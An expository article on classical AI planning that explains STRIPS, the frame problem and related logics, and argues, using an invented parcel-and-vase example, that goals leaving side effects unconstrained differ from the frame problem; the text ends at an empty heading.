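# Side effects that a planner's goal leaves unconstrained, and the frame problem

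## What does a planner's goal say, and what does it leave open?

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called a planner, takes a description of the present situation, a set of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. The goal is usually short. Someone who wants a parcel delivered to the office specifies that the parcel should be there, but seldom adds that the furniture should be undamaged. In classical planning, the simplest form of automated planning, any sequence that makes the facts listed in the goal true is a correct answer, whatever else it changes. Those other changes are called side effects.

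The frame problem is a related, better-known difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing every non-effect. Both problems involve unmentioned facts, but side effects arise from what the goal omits rather than from what the description of an action omits. A planner can predict every consequence of its actions correctly and still break a vase if its goal doesn't require the vase to stay intact.

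### The original STRIPS

Classical planning took its form from STRIPS (the STanford Research Institute Problem Solver), a program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote around 1970 for a robot that rolled between rooms and pushed large boxes. The group called the robot Shakey because its television camera shook so much, as Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recall in *STRIPS, a retrospective*. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described the design in *STRIPS* before they had finished the program, and Fikes and Nilsson (1971) reported three solved tasks in a journal article, also titled *STRIPS*.

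STRIPS starts from a world model, a collection of logical formulas about the rooms, the boxes and the robot. The user supplies a goal, which is also a formula, and a set of operators, one for each kind of action the robot can take. Each operator has a precondition that must hold before the robot can act, an add list of formulas that become true, and a delete list of formulas that stop holding. For example, the robot can push a box from place m to place n only if it and the box are both at m. The delete list removes those two facts, and the add list puts the robot and the box at n. Every formula on neither list carries over unchanged, a rule that planning researchers call the frame assumption.

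To find a plan, STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from the current world model with a theorem prover, a program that derives formulas from other formulas. If the proof fails, STRIPS looks for an operator whose add list would let the proof go further, and takes that operator's precondition as a new subgoal. It repeats this until it reaches a precondition that already holds. STRIPS ignores delete lists when choosing a promising operator, as Fikes and Nilsson point out in a footnote to the retrospective. It uses them afterwards to compute the new world model, and a deletion interferes with the plan only if it removes something that the goal or a later precondition needs.

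One of the three tasks in the 1971 article was to turn on a light whose switch was too high for the robot to reach. The goal was a single formula stating that the switch is on. STRIPS took 113 seconds to find a six-step plan, which was to go to box 1, climb onto it, climb off, push it to the switch, climb back on and turn on the light. Fikes and Nilsson remarked that the solution was not optimal; the first climb was unnecessary. The real Shakey could not climb boxes or work switches, so it never carried out the plan. The plan ends with the light on, box 1 moved from its original place and the robot standing on top of it. The goal did not require the robot to return the box or climb down, so STRIPS included no steps for either.

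In the 1970 report's worked example, the goal is for object B to be at place k and object C to be anywhere except place c, where it starts. The robot goes to c, pushes C to place b, and then pushes B from b to k. The goal didn't favor b over any other allowed place for C. The search left C's destination open until the next step, pushing B, required the robot to be at b, and then it chose b.

### The modern definition

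Present-day work uses a leaner version. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), take theirs from a textbook by Geffner and Bonet and define a STRIPS planning problem as a tuple ⟨F, I, A, G⟩:

- F is a finite set of fluents, meaning facts about the world that actions can make true or false, such as "the vase is intact".
- I, a subset of F, is the initial state.
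- A is a finite set of actions. Each action a has a precondition list Pre(a), an add list Add(a) and a delete list Del(a), all of them subsets of F.
- G, a subset of F, is the goal condition.

A state s is the set of fluents that are true at one moment. An action a is applicable in s if Pre(a) ⊆ s, and the state that follows it is

δ(s, a) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a).

In words: strike out the fluents on the delete list, write in those on the add list, and keep the rest. A sequence of actions solves the problem if each action is applicable when its turn comes and the final state, sₙ, passes one test:

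G ⊆ sₙ.

The test covers only the members of G. It does not compare the final state with the initial one or check the states in between.

Definitions of STRIPS vary slightly. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) applies additions before deletions, which matters only for a fluent on both lists, and *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) forbids such an overlap. The core definition has stayed the same for decades, and *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) still calls STRIPS the standard formalism for describing planning problems.

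A task often has several plans, and the definition so far doesn't rank them. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* (2025) distinguishes satisficing planning, which accepts any plan, from optimal planning, which requires a best one. In *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026), every action has a cost, and the optimal plan is the one with the lowest total cost. If all actions cost the same, that is the shortest plan.

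### Facts missing from a state and facts missing from a goal

In the modern definition, a fluent that does not appear in a state is false. This is the closed-world assumption, which Raymond Reiter formulated for databases. In an airline example from his *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), if no entry shows Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that it does not.

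Reiter also worked through an example of a school with four teachers, a to d, and three students, A to C. The database lists the four pairs in which the teacher teaches the student. If we ask who does not teach student B, ordinary logic gives no names, because a missing entry proves nothing. To get an answer, someone would have to enter the other eight pairs as negative facts. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is c and d, the two teachers with no entry for B. But Reiter wrote that the assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented".

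The original STRIPS treated a fact missing from its world model as unproved rather than false, though a common simplification is to say it assumed such facts were false. A world model in the 1971 program could contain any formula of first-order logic, including general rules such as "an object in one place is not in a different place", and a theorem prover derived what followed. Deleting a formula didn't declare it false either. In the 1970 report, the delete list picks out the formulas that "can no longer be guaranteed true".

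This freedom made it easy for the database to keep formulas that were no longer true. Suppose the program derives and stores the formula that two boxes are next to each other. When the robot pushes one box away, the delete list removes the box's old position, but the stored formula stays unless something removes it too. To handle this, Fikes and Nilsson recorded the basic facts on which each derived formula depended, but the general weakness remained. *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus* (McCarthy, 1985) reports Vladimir Lifschitz's observation that a working STRIPS system can become inconsistent after someone adds a true formula to its database, because the formula may stay there after it stops being true. McCarthy noted that this problem does not arise when the database holds only independent atomic facts, which a program can add and delete one at a time.

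The closed-world assumption is another reason for the same restriction. Reiter showed that a database containing only "a or b" becomes inconsistent under this assumption. Neither a nor b is provable, so both count as false, but "a or b" requires at least one of them to be true. A plain list of true facts cannot produce this contradiction.

Lifschitz's paper, "On the semantics of STRIPS", appeared in *Reasoning about actions and plans*, the volume of a 1986 workshop. In 1993, Fikes and Nilsson described their early treatment of the frame problem as vague and flawed, and pointed to Lifschitz's paper for a satisfactory account. Abdulaziz and Lammich, in *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*, later verified Lifschitz's main result by computer, for states of the modern kind. In their file *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, the description of an action is sound if the listed changes happen, true facts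 not on the delete list stay true, and false facts not on the add list stay false. The theorem is that if the initial description is accurate and every action description is sound, the planner's description of the world after any plan is accurate too. The theorem does not address whether anybody would want the predicted state.

Goals and states are both subsets of F, but the closed-world assumption applies only to states. It makes any fluent missing from a state false, whereas a fluent missing from the goal may end up true or false. If F has n fluents and the goal G has k of them, then 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ possible truth assignments satisfy the goal. The same difference between states and goals appears in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which researchers use to write planning tasks for computers to read. According to the guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, the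 initial-state section lists every true fact and all others are false by definition, whereas the goal section is a condition for the planner to satisfy.

A goal can in principle specify the final value of every variable, so that a plan has to get all of them right. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS* (2026), a theoretical study of a very restricted class of tasks, considers only goals of this kind. A user writing such a goal would have to choose a final value for every variable in the model, including many they have no opinion about, such as where the robot should be standing.

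### A parcel and a vase

The following example is invented. A robot has to take a parcel from a store to an office. It can go straight across, through a space where a vase stands in the way, or it can go round by a corridor. F has ten fluents: at-store, at-corridor, at-office, parcel-in-store, parcel-held, parcel-in-office, vase-intact, door-shut, floor-clean and light-off. The initial state is

I = {at-store, parcel-in-store, vase-intact, door-shut, floor-clean, light-off},

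and by the closed-world assumption the other four fluents are false. The goal is G = {parcel-in-office}. The robot has five actions.

| Action | Precondition | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up | at-store, parcel-in-store | parcel-held | parcel-in-store |
| go-straight-across | at-store | at-office | at-store, vase-intact |
| enter-corridor | at-store | at-corridor | at-store |
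| leave-corridor | at-corridor | at-office | at-corridor |
| put-down | at-office, parcel-held | parcel-in-office | parcel-held |

The vase is no surprise to this planner: vase-intact is on the delete list of go-straight-across, so the model predicts the breakage correctly.

Ten fluents allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 truth assignments. The goal fixes one fluent and leaves nine free, so 512 assignments satisfy it, and the vase is broken in 256 of those. Most of the 512 are impossible (the robot is in three places at once, or in none), and the five actions can reach only ten states. Two of those ten satisfy the goal, and the only two plans that solve the task end in them.

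The first plan has three actions. Door-shut, floor-clean and light-off don't appear on any action's lists, so they stay true throughout, and the table leaves them out.

| Action | Other fluents true afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | at-store, parcel-in-store, vase-intact |
| pick-up | at-store, parcel-held, vase-intact |
| go-straight-across | at-office, parcel-held |
| put-down | at-office, parcel-in-office |

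In the middle step, the transition rule deletes at-store and vase-intact and adds at-office. The second plan has four actions and uses the corridor.

| Action | Other fluents true afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | at-store, parcel-in-store, vase-intact |
| pick-up | at-store, parcel-held, vase-intact |
| enter-corridor | at-corridor, parcel-held, vase-intact |
| leave-corridor | at-office, parcel-held, vase-intact |
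| put-down | at-office, parcel-in-office, vase-intact |

Both plans are valid because every action is applicable when its turn comes and both final states contain parcel-in-office. The final states differ only in vase-intact. With equal action costs, an optimal planner must return the three-action plan, which breaks the vase, rather than the four-action plan, which uses the corridor. A satisficing planner may return either, but a search that tries shorter sequences first will also find the three-action plan first.

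A planner that works backwards from the goal, as STRIPS did, starts with parcel-in-office, which is on the add list of put-down. Put-down requires at-office and parcel-held. Go-straight-across and leave-corridor both add at-office, and pick-up adds parcel-held. Vase-intact is not in the goal or any precondition, so the search never checks it.

A designer can repair the example in two ways. One is to add vase-intact to the goal, so that the three-action plan no longer achieves it. The other is to give going straight across a cost above 2 and every other action a cost of 1, so that the corridor route has the lower total cost. Both repairs protect only the vase, and both depend on someone having thought of it beforehand. A new shortcut that muddied the floor or left the door open would still achieve the goal.

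### What counts as a side effect

Klassen and colleagues informally define a side effect as any change to the state that results from a plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. They also give a formal definition, which lets a program count side effects. The broken vase is a side effect of the three-action plan. The robot's arrival in the office is a side effect of both plans, and so is the parcel's absence from the store, which no delivery could avoid.

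The definition covers good and bad side effects alike, because ⟨F, I, A, G⟩ contains nothing that could separate them. A state either passes the goal test or fails it, and no fluent outside the goal is worth more than another. A side effect is negative if the user, or someone else it affects, would object to it, and that depends on who they are and what they want to do next. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a robot that still has a screwdriver when its plan ends. This may help the robot with its next job, but it is a nuisance to everyone else in the house who needs a screwdriver.

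## What is the frame problem, and why does solving it not prevent harm?

The frame problem is slightly older than STRIPS. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) gave it its name in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, after trying to prove an obvious fact about a telephone call.

McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in formal logic, that a strategy will achieve its goal. Their notation, the situation calculus, treats the state of the world at one moment as an object called a situation. Each action leads from one situation to another. Statements such as "p has a telephone", called fluents, can be true in one situation and false in another.

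In the example, a person p looks up q's number in the telephone book and dials it. The premises are that p has the book and a telephone, that the book lists q, and that q is at home. Two further premises are that looking up a listed number gives p the right number, and that someone who has a telephone and dials the number of a person who is at home will talk to that person. It seems to follow that p will talk to q.

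McCarthy and Hayes found that their premises didn't prove that p could get into conversation with q by looking up q's number and dialing it. The premises include that p has a telephone and q is at home in the starting situation, but p dials in the situation after the look-up. No premise rules out that looking up a number makes p's telephone disappear or causes q to leave home.

McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by enlarging the premise about looking up numbers. Under the new premise, the look-up gives p the number, leaves q in the same place and leaves p with the same possessions. They called these additions "quite ad hoc", and every other action would need its own set. They wrote that with n actions and m fluents, one might need mn such conditions. *Monotonic solution of the frame problem* opens with a later remark by Hayes about this frustration. He said one feels that there should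 be an economical way to specify what an action changes without listing everything it leaves alone, "yet there doesn't seem to be any other way to do it".

The parcel example from the previous section has five actions and ten fluents, so there are 50 action-fluent pairs. The add and delete lists contain 11 changes. The other 39 pairs are non-effects, such as "picking up the parcel leaves the door shut", and a purely logical description needs a statement for each. An eleventh fluent that no action affects, such as whether a window is open, would require five more statements.

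### Frame axioms and the STRIPS convention

A frame axiom states that an action leaves a fluent unchanged. Planners of the time needed these axioms in practice. Green's *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1969) turned planning into theorem proving with a program called QA3. The user's problem becomes a conjecture that a certain kind of state exists, such as one in which an object is at position d. If QA3 proves the conjecture, the proof also constructs the state as a chain of actions applied to the starting state. In Green's first example, the actions are to push the object from b to c and then from c to d.

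Fikes and Nilsson used Green's system to explain why they were building a different one. To describe a robot's movement in it, someone has to add an axiom that, in simplified notation, reads

Object(b, s) ∧ At(b, p, s) → At(b, p, go(q, r, s)).

In words, if object b is at place p in state s, it is still at p after the robot goes from q to r. Writing such axioms is tedious, and using them takes a lot of computation. If a box's position matters to the plan, the theorem prover may have to prove again after every move that the box is still there.

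McCarthy and Hayes had already suggested solving the problem by attaching a group of fluents to a "frame" and describing an action by the fluents it changes, "all others being presumed unchanged". They modeled this on the assignment statement in programming languages, which changes one variable and leaves the rest of the computer's memory as it was. STRIPS makes a similar frame assumption. A procedure outside the logic copies every relation that the action's description doesn't name into the next world model. The theorem prover works within one world model at a time and never has to prove that anything persisted.

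### Persistence by default and the Yale shooting problem

Researchers who wanted to reason about change in logic could not use this shortcut, so they needed a rule of inference to replace it. Lifschitz (2012), in *Logic programming solution to the frame problem*, calls the underlying idea the commonsense law of inertia: by default, we may presume that whatever held before an action still holds after it.

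Classical logic cannot express such a default, because adding an axiom never cancels an earlier conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* explains that the law of inertia has an open-ended set of exceptions. Moving an object normally doesn't change its colour, but moving it into a pot of paint does. Someone who learns of the paint should be able to withdraw the conclusion about colour without having listed the exception in advance. Logics that allow this are called nonmonotonic, and in the early 1980s many researchers expected them to solve the frame problem.

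Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested that expectation on a very small story, which became known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a person who was alive at the start. There are four axioms:

1. The person is alive in the initial situation, S₀.
2. After a load action, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the person is dead afterwards, and the shooting is "abnormal" with respect to the fact that the person is alive.
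4. A fact that holds before an event also holds after it, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

The fourth axiom expresses persistence. To make it a default, Hanks and McDermott used McCarthy's method of circumscription, which adds an axiom so that nothing counts as abnormal unless the other axioms require it. Circumscription keeps only the minimal assignments of truth values, which satisfy the other axioms and whose set of abnormalities cannot shrink without violating those axioms. A conclusion follows only if it is true in all the minimal assignments.

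The expected result is that the gun stays loaded during the wait and the person dies. This assignment has one abnormality, in the shooting, but a second assignment also has only one.

| Situation | Expected assignment | Unexpected assignment |
|---|---|---|
| S₀, at the start | alive | alive |
| S₁, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S₂, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
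| S₃, after shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | being alive ends with the shooting | being loaded ends with the wait |

Reasoning backwards from the end gives the unexpected assignment. If the shooting was normal, the person is still alive in S₃, so by axiom 3 the gun cannot have been loaded in S₂. It was loaded in S₁, so by axiom 4 the wait must have been abnormal. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, and both assignments are minimal. We can therefore conclude only that the person is either alive or dead in S₃.

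Hanks and McDermott obtained the same result in Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic. They argued that people make assumptions of normality in order of time, starting with the earliest, so that abnormalities occur as late as possible. None of the three logics could express that preference. Yoav Shoham and Lifschitz were already working on logics that could, but Hanks and McDermott thought that the preference itself then determined the conclusions and the logic merely restated it. They also doubted that the preference was right in general, since after a wait of several years it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

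### Successor-state axioms

Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus: A Simple Solution (Sometimes)*, found a solution that needs no nonmonotonic logic. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, explain this solution using the example of breakable objects and credit earlier ideas of Haas, Schubert and Pednault.

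The designer first writes down the effects of actions. Dropping a fragile object breaks it, a bomb that explodes next to an object breaks it, and repairing an object makes it unbroken. The designer then groups these effects by fluent instead of by action. For a fluent F, let γ⁺ be the condition under which action a makes F true in situation s, and γ⁻ the condition under which a makes F false. For "broken", γ⁺ covers the dropping and the bomb, and γ⁻ covers the repair.

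Then comes the decisive assumption, that these lists are complete. If F changes from false to true, γ⁺ must have held, and if it changes from true to false, γ⁻ must have held. From this, a mechanical procedure yields one successor-state axiom for each fluent:

Poss(a, s) → [ F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)) ].

Here Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in situation s, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing a in s. F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

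In the parcel example no action mends the vase, and only going straight across breaks it. The axiom for vase-intact is therefore

Poss(a, s) → [ vase-intact(do(a, s)) ↔ vase-intact(s) ∧ a ≠ go-straight-across ].

Because a stands for any action, this one line replaces four frame axioms, for picking up the parcel, entering the corridor, leaving it and putting the parcel down. It also needs trivial axioms saying that actions with different names are different. The whole example needs ten successor-state axioms instead of 39 frame axioms, and an eleventh fluent would add one axiom instead of five. If the robot later learned to mend vases, the designer would add "a = mend-vase or" to the start of the right-hand side.

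The general formula has the same form as the STRIPS transition rule, with γ⁺ corresponding to the add list and γ⁻ to the delete list. Reiter's version expresses that rule in classical logic and allows an action's effects to depend on circumstances, such as whether the dropped object was fragile.

It also solves the Yale shooting problem. Only loading makes the gun loaded, and nothing in the four axioms unloads it, so the gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading or the gun was already loaded. The person is alive after an action if and only if they were alive before and the action was not a shooting with a loaded gun. Applying these conditions from S₀ onward, we find that the gun is loaded in S₁ and S₂ and the person is not alive in S₃. The completeness assumption rules out the unexpected assignment, in which waiting unloads the gun.

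The solution works only if that assumption holds. Bacchus and colleagues point out that it fails when the domain has general constraints, such as "if x is on y, then y is not on x", because an action can then have indirect effects that nobody listed. Other researchers have extended the method to some of these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry lists further complications, including simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes and continuous change, but still describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved".

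The same entry separates the technical problem from larger questions that philosophers have attached to the name. The main one is how a thinker with a vast number of beliefs could work out which of them an action affects without examining them all. Appealing to relevance doesn't answer this question, because relevance depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the relevant result is a cup it can fill if the task is making tea, and a bare shelf if the task is cleaning the cupboard.

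The philosopher Jerry Fodor also questioned the law of inertia. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes a fact about every particle in the universe. The law that most things stay the same therefore holds only for a sensible choice of fluents, and no logic supplies that choice. The number of side effects a plan has also depends on which fluents are chosen.

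### What will persist and what should persist

All of these methods serve prediction. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) defines prediction as working out the state that results from an action, and planning as determining which actions will make a system evolve as the agent wishes. The frame problem is part of prediction because it concerns what will stay the same after an action, while the side-effect problem is part of specifying the agent's wishes, which includes what should stay the same.

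The frame problem and the problem of unconstrained side effects are easy to confuse because the meaning of an omission depends on where it occurs. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* treats the closed-world assumption and the persistence of facts as separate kinds of default. Omissions from goals and everyday requests follow yet other rules.

| Where vase-intact is missing | What the omission means |
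|---|---|
| A description of the present state | The vase is broken (closed-world assumption) |
| The add and delete lists of an action | The action leaves the vase as it was (frame assumption) |
| The goal of a planner | The vase may end up intact or broken |
| A request from one person to another | Usually, leave the vase alone |

The harm comes from the conflict between the last two rows. When a person turns a request into a goal by writing down the part they would have said aloud, they change the meaning of everything they left out. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) suggests that people leave out so much because the room they live in already satisfies most of their preferences, which makes these easy to forget. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that when a machine's objective covers one task and ignores the rest of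 the environment, it "implicitly expresses indifference" to things that it might be harmful to change.

With all ten successor-state axioms, the planner in the parcel example can prove that if the robot picks up the parcel, goes straight across and puts it down, the parcel will be in the office and the vase will be broken. The goal requires only that the parcel be in the office, so with equal action costs an optimal planner still returns this plan.

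The axiom for vase-intact does not affect the planner's choice, because vase-intact does not appear in the goal, in any precondition or in any other fluent's successor-state axiom. Deleting the axiom, or replacing it with a false one under which the vase survives everything, would leave the planner with the same plans at the same costs. Better prediction can change a planner's choice only through facts that the goal, the preconditions or the costs depend on.

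Green's work also shows that how a planner handles persistence is independent of how permissive its goals are. His formulation used explicit axioms for everything, including what each action left unchanged, yet its goals were as permissive as those of STRIPS. Green remarked that he would accept as a plan "any sequence that leads us to a satisfactory state within the target class".

Protecting the vase still requires a solution to the frame problem. Suppose the goal is parcel-in-office and vase-intact, and the planner has frame axioms for the robot and the parcel but none for the vase. It can prove that going straight across breaks the vase, so it rejects that plan. But it cannot prove that the vase survives the corridor route, or even the robot picking up the parcel, so it rejects that plan too. Although the user has specified the right goal, the planner cannot prove that any plan achieves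 it.

The default that works well for actions is too strict for goals. It would require every fluent that the goal doesn't mention to end with the value it had at the start. In the parcel example, this rules out every plan, because the parcel would have to be in the office and also still in the store. People don't follow such a strict rule either. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. People who ask for an omelette don't mention the eggs, but they don't mind when the cook breaks them. The unspoken rule is closer to "change nothing that the task doesn't require", and even that is too strict when the only way to avoid a small disturbance is a very long detour.

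The defaults are also checked differently. Whether painting a chair moves it is a matter of fact, so a designer can watch what happens and correct the description, but people's preferences determine whether the vase should stay intact. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) therefore refers to what the user expects or wants, not what the planner expects, so a breakage that the planner predicted perfectly still counts as a negative side effect.

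### "Frame problem" as a name for side effects

Several works on AI safety nevertheless connect side effects with the frame problem, some more carefully than others. Most concern reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards instead of receiving a goal condition. Krakovna and colleagues write, accurately but without elaborating, that the side effects problem "is related to the frame problem in classical AI", and cite McCarthy and Hayes.

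Shah and colleagues draw an analogy between the frame problem and specifying a reward. They describe the frame problem as the need to specify what stays the same as well as what changes. Similarly, they write, a reward is likely to specify what to do but may omit what not to do, which they call the frame properties. They place formal verification between the two. In this practice of proving that a computer program meets its specification, someone has to list the many quantities that the program does not change. This middle case is helpful because a statement such as "this procedure leaves the account balance alone" is a requirement for the programmer and a prediction for anyone who uses the procedure. A planner's action descriptions serve only as predictions, so any requirement to leave something unchanged has to come from somewhere else.

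*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) says that avoiding side effects "poses a version of the 'frame problem'", because each action can have many effects and it is impractical to penalize all the bad ones explicitly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats the sentence. The quotation marks around "frame problem" are appropriate because the resemblance is only partial. Both problems involve a list too long to write out, but McCarthy and Hayes had to list the things an action leaves unchanged, whereas here the list is of its effects.

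*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) says that users may neglect to specify which elements of the environment "ought not to be changed", and calls this "the classic frame problem". It cites Murray Shanahan, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on the problem. But neither the problem that McCarthy and Hayes named nor the technical problem in Shanahan's entry is about what ought to stay unchanged. The wider philosophical question about relevance is closer, since an agent given a short instruction has to work out which of countless unmentioned facts matter. However, philosophers raised that question about keeping beliefs accurate, and an agent could keep every belief accurate and still break the vase.

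The label is therefore an analogy in all of these places. Logicians had more or less solved the classic frame problem by the 1990s, so a reader who takes the label literally might wrongly expect their solutions to work for incomplete instructions too. Reiter's axioms let a planner derive what each action will do to the vase, but not whether the user wants to keep it.

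## What happens when the planner's model leaves an effect out?

In the parcel example, the planner predicts that going straight across will break the vase, and it takes that route because the goal permits it. A planner can also do the same damage without predicting it, because every planning model simplifies the world and leaves out some real effects of actions. Even a carefully written goal may not protect against these effects, as two small changes to the parcel model show.

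The first change removes vase-intact from F, the set of fluents, and therefore from the initial state and the delete list of go-straight-across. The robot still breaks the vase if it goes that way, but the model no longer represents the breakage. The three-action plan and the four-action corridor plan now end in the same modelled state, so the planner can choose between them only by cost. The user cannot protect the vase by adding vase-intact to the goal, because a goal can contain only members of F. A designer could still raise the cost of going straight across, but only after learning about the vase from a source other than the model.

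The second change keeps vase-intact in F but leaves it off the delete list of go-straight-across. By the frame assumption, the planner then predicts that the vase survives every action. Suppose a user asks for both parcel-in-office and vase-intact. With the complete model, the robot has to take the corridor to meet this goal. But both plans pass the goal test in the altered model, so an optimal planner returns the shorter one, which breaks the vase even though the user correctly asked for it to stay intact.

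| Model | Goal | Route of the cheapest plan | Vase as predicted | Vase in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | parcel-in-office | straight across | broken | broken |
| Complete | parcel-in-office, vase-intact | corridor | intact | intact |
| No fluent for the vase | parcel-in-office | straight across | no prediction | broken |
| Vase-intact missing from the delete list | parcel-in-office, vase-intact | straight across | intact | broken |

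Lifschitz's theorem guarantees accurate predictions only if every action description is sound. The incomplete delete list makes the description of go-straight-across unsound, so the theorem doesn't apply. But if the fluent itself is missing from the model, every description is still sound for the nine remaining fluents, and all the planner's predictions come true even though the vase is broken.

Checking the plan while the robot carries it out, known as execution monitoring, helps little. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) traces the practice to the early 1970s, when researchers developed it to deal with inaccurate models. A monitor that tracks whether the goal is still achievable would detect the incomplete delete list only after the vase had broken, and would detect nothing if the model has no fluent for the vase.

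### Indirect effects and unlisted conditions

Designers leave effects out partly because many effects are indirect. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) describes the ramification problem as follows: an action may have many indirect effects that follow from general constraints of the domain and appear nowhere in the action's description. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard with a spoon in the cup. The spoon moves too, but a designer thinking about cups will have listed only the cup's new position. A planner that relies on the frame assumption then predicts that the spoon is still in the cupboard.

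The designer could write one version of the action for a cup with a spoon in it and another for an empty cup. But with n small objects that may each be in the cup or not, this takes 2ⁿ versions, or 1,024 for ten objects. Richer planning languages avoid the repetition with conditional effects, or with a general rule that a container's contents move with it, but the designer still has to realize that a moved cup may have something in it.

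Most symbolic AI programs save computation by not checking for further changes. Drew McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry. The robot in the example would update the cup's position and the cupboard's contents, but would not check for a spoon, because its goal doesn't involve one.

The qualification problem is that an action's success depends on more preconditions than anyone can list. McCarthy and Hayes noticed it in their telephone example. Their repaired premises prove that the call will succeed, but the page may be torn out of the book, someone may have inked over the number, the telephone system may be out of order, or q, the person being called, may suddenly be incapacitated. A designer could add a condition to rule out each of these possibilities, but could always think of more. McCarthy and Hayes suggested writing that the call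 *normally* succeeds. The program would then conclude that the call will probably succeed, unless the database records a problem such as a telephone failure. They warned that the idea was tentative and might turn out to be useless.

When the planner's model omits an effect, the plan can still succeed, so nobody has an obvious reason to look for the omission. An omitted precondition usually makes a plan fail visibly. If the corridor door is locked, the parcel doesn't arrive, and someone will look for the reason. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, by Sandhya Saisubramanian, Shlomo Zilberstein and Ece Kamar, makes a similar distinction between negative side effects that stop an agent from completing its task, which are relatively easy to identify, and those that don't interfere with the task, which are typically difficult to identify at design time.

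### Dennett's three robots

*Cognitive Wheels* (1984), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, opens with a story about three robots that illustrates how hard it is to foresee side effects. One robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb explodes, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact in its database but hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along. Dennett attributes the mistake to the frame assumption that STRIPS makes.

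The designers' next robot, R1D1, deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. It proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off while it is proving that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. The designers then build R2D1, which labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant to its project so it can ignore the irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off again while R2D1 is still outside the room, adding to a list of thousands of implications to ignore.

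More knowledge would not have saved R1D1. Dennett imagines that it has the correct probability of every effect it could detect, including 0.997 that the bomb stays on the wagon. R1D1 would still have to find this item among all the others in time. Adding axioms about relevance doesn't solve the problem either, as Dennett argues, following the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. In classical logic, a new axiom never cancels a conclusion, so these axioms leave all the unwanted conclusions in place and add statements about how irrelevant they are.

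A classical planner computes only the listed changes, so it doesn't get stuck like R1D1 or R2D1, but it can make R1's mistake of overlooking a side effect.

In Dennett's story, the overlooked effect matters to the robot's goal, because the bomb comes out with the battery. Breaking a vase in the wagon's path would not affect the battery's rescue, so R2D1 should label the breakage irrelevant. Even a robot that labelled every implication correctly and instantly would run the vase over. To protect other people's belongings, it would need a standard of relevance that includes more than its own goal.

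Philosophers later argued about whether a program could judge relevance at all. Fodor held that anything an agent knows could bear on the consequences of an action, so no limit set in advance is safe. He compared the robot's difficulty to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. Hubert Dreyfus objected that listing which facts are relevant in which context leads to a regress, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains. To recognize the context, the program must first pick out its relevant features, which requires a wider context. Dreyfus blamed the problem partly on the assumption in mainstream AI and cognitive science that representations guide intelligent behaviour, as Wheeler (2008) summarizes it in *Cognition in Context*.

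One reply appeals to bounded rationality, the idea that a rational agent has to make do with limited time and computing power. People, such as novice chess players, often fail to foresee consequences that they had all the information to work out, so it is unreasonable to demand more of a robot. Dennett notes that people who carefully plan how to move a piano still run into foreseeable obstacles and side effects. They manage by remembering stories of other people's mistakes and checking often as they go. Fodor answered that human limitations may justify limiting what a program considers, but they don't determine where to set the limit.

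Fodor's answer is good if the aim is to explain human thinking. An engineer might accept a robot that overlooks harmful effects no more often than a careful person does, even if nobody can say how it judges relevance. But bounded rationality excuses only a failure to work out what the agent's knowledge implies. If the model has no fluent for the vase, the planner would not predict the breakage even with unlimited time to think.

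### Why hand-built models hid the problem

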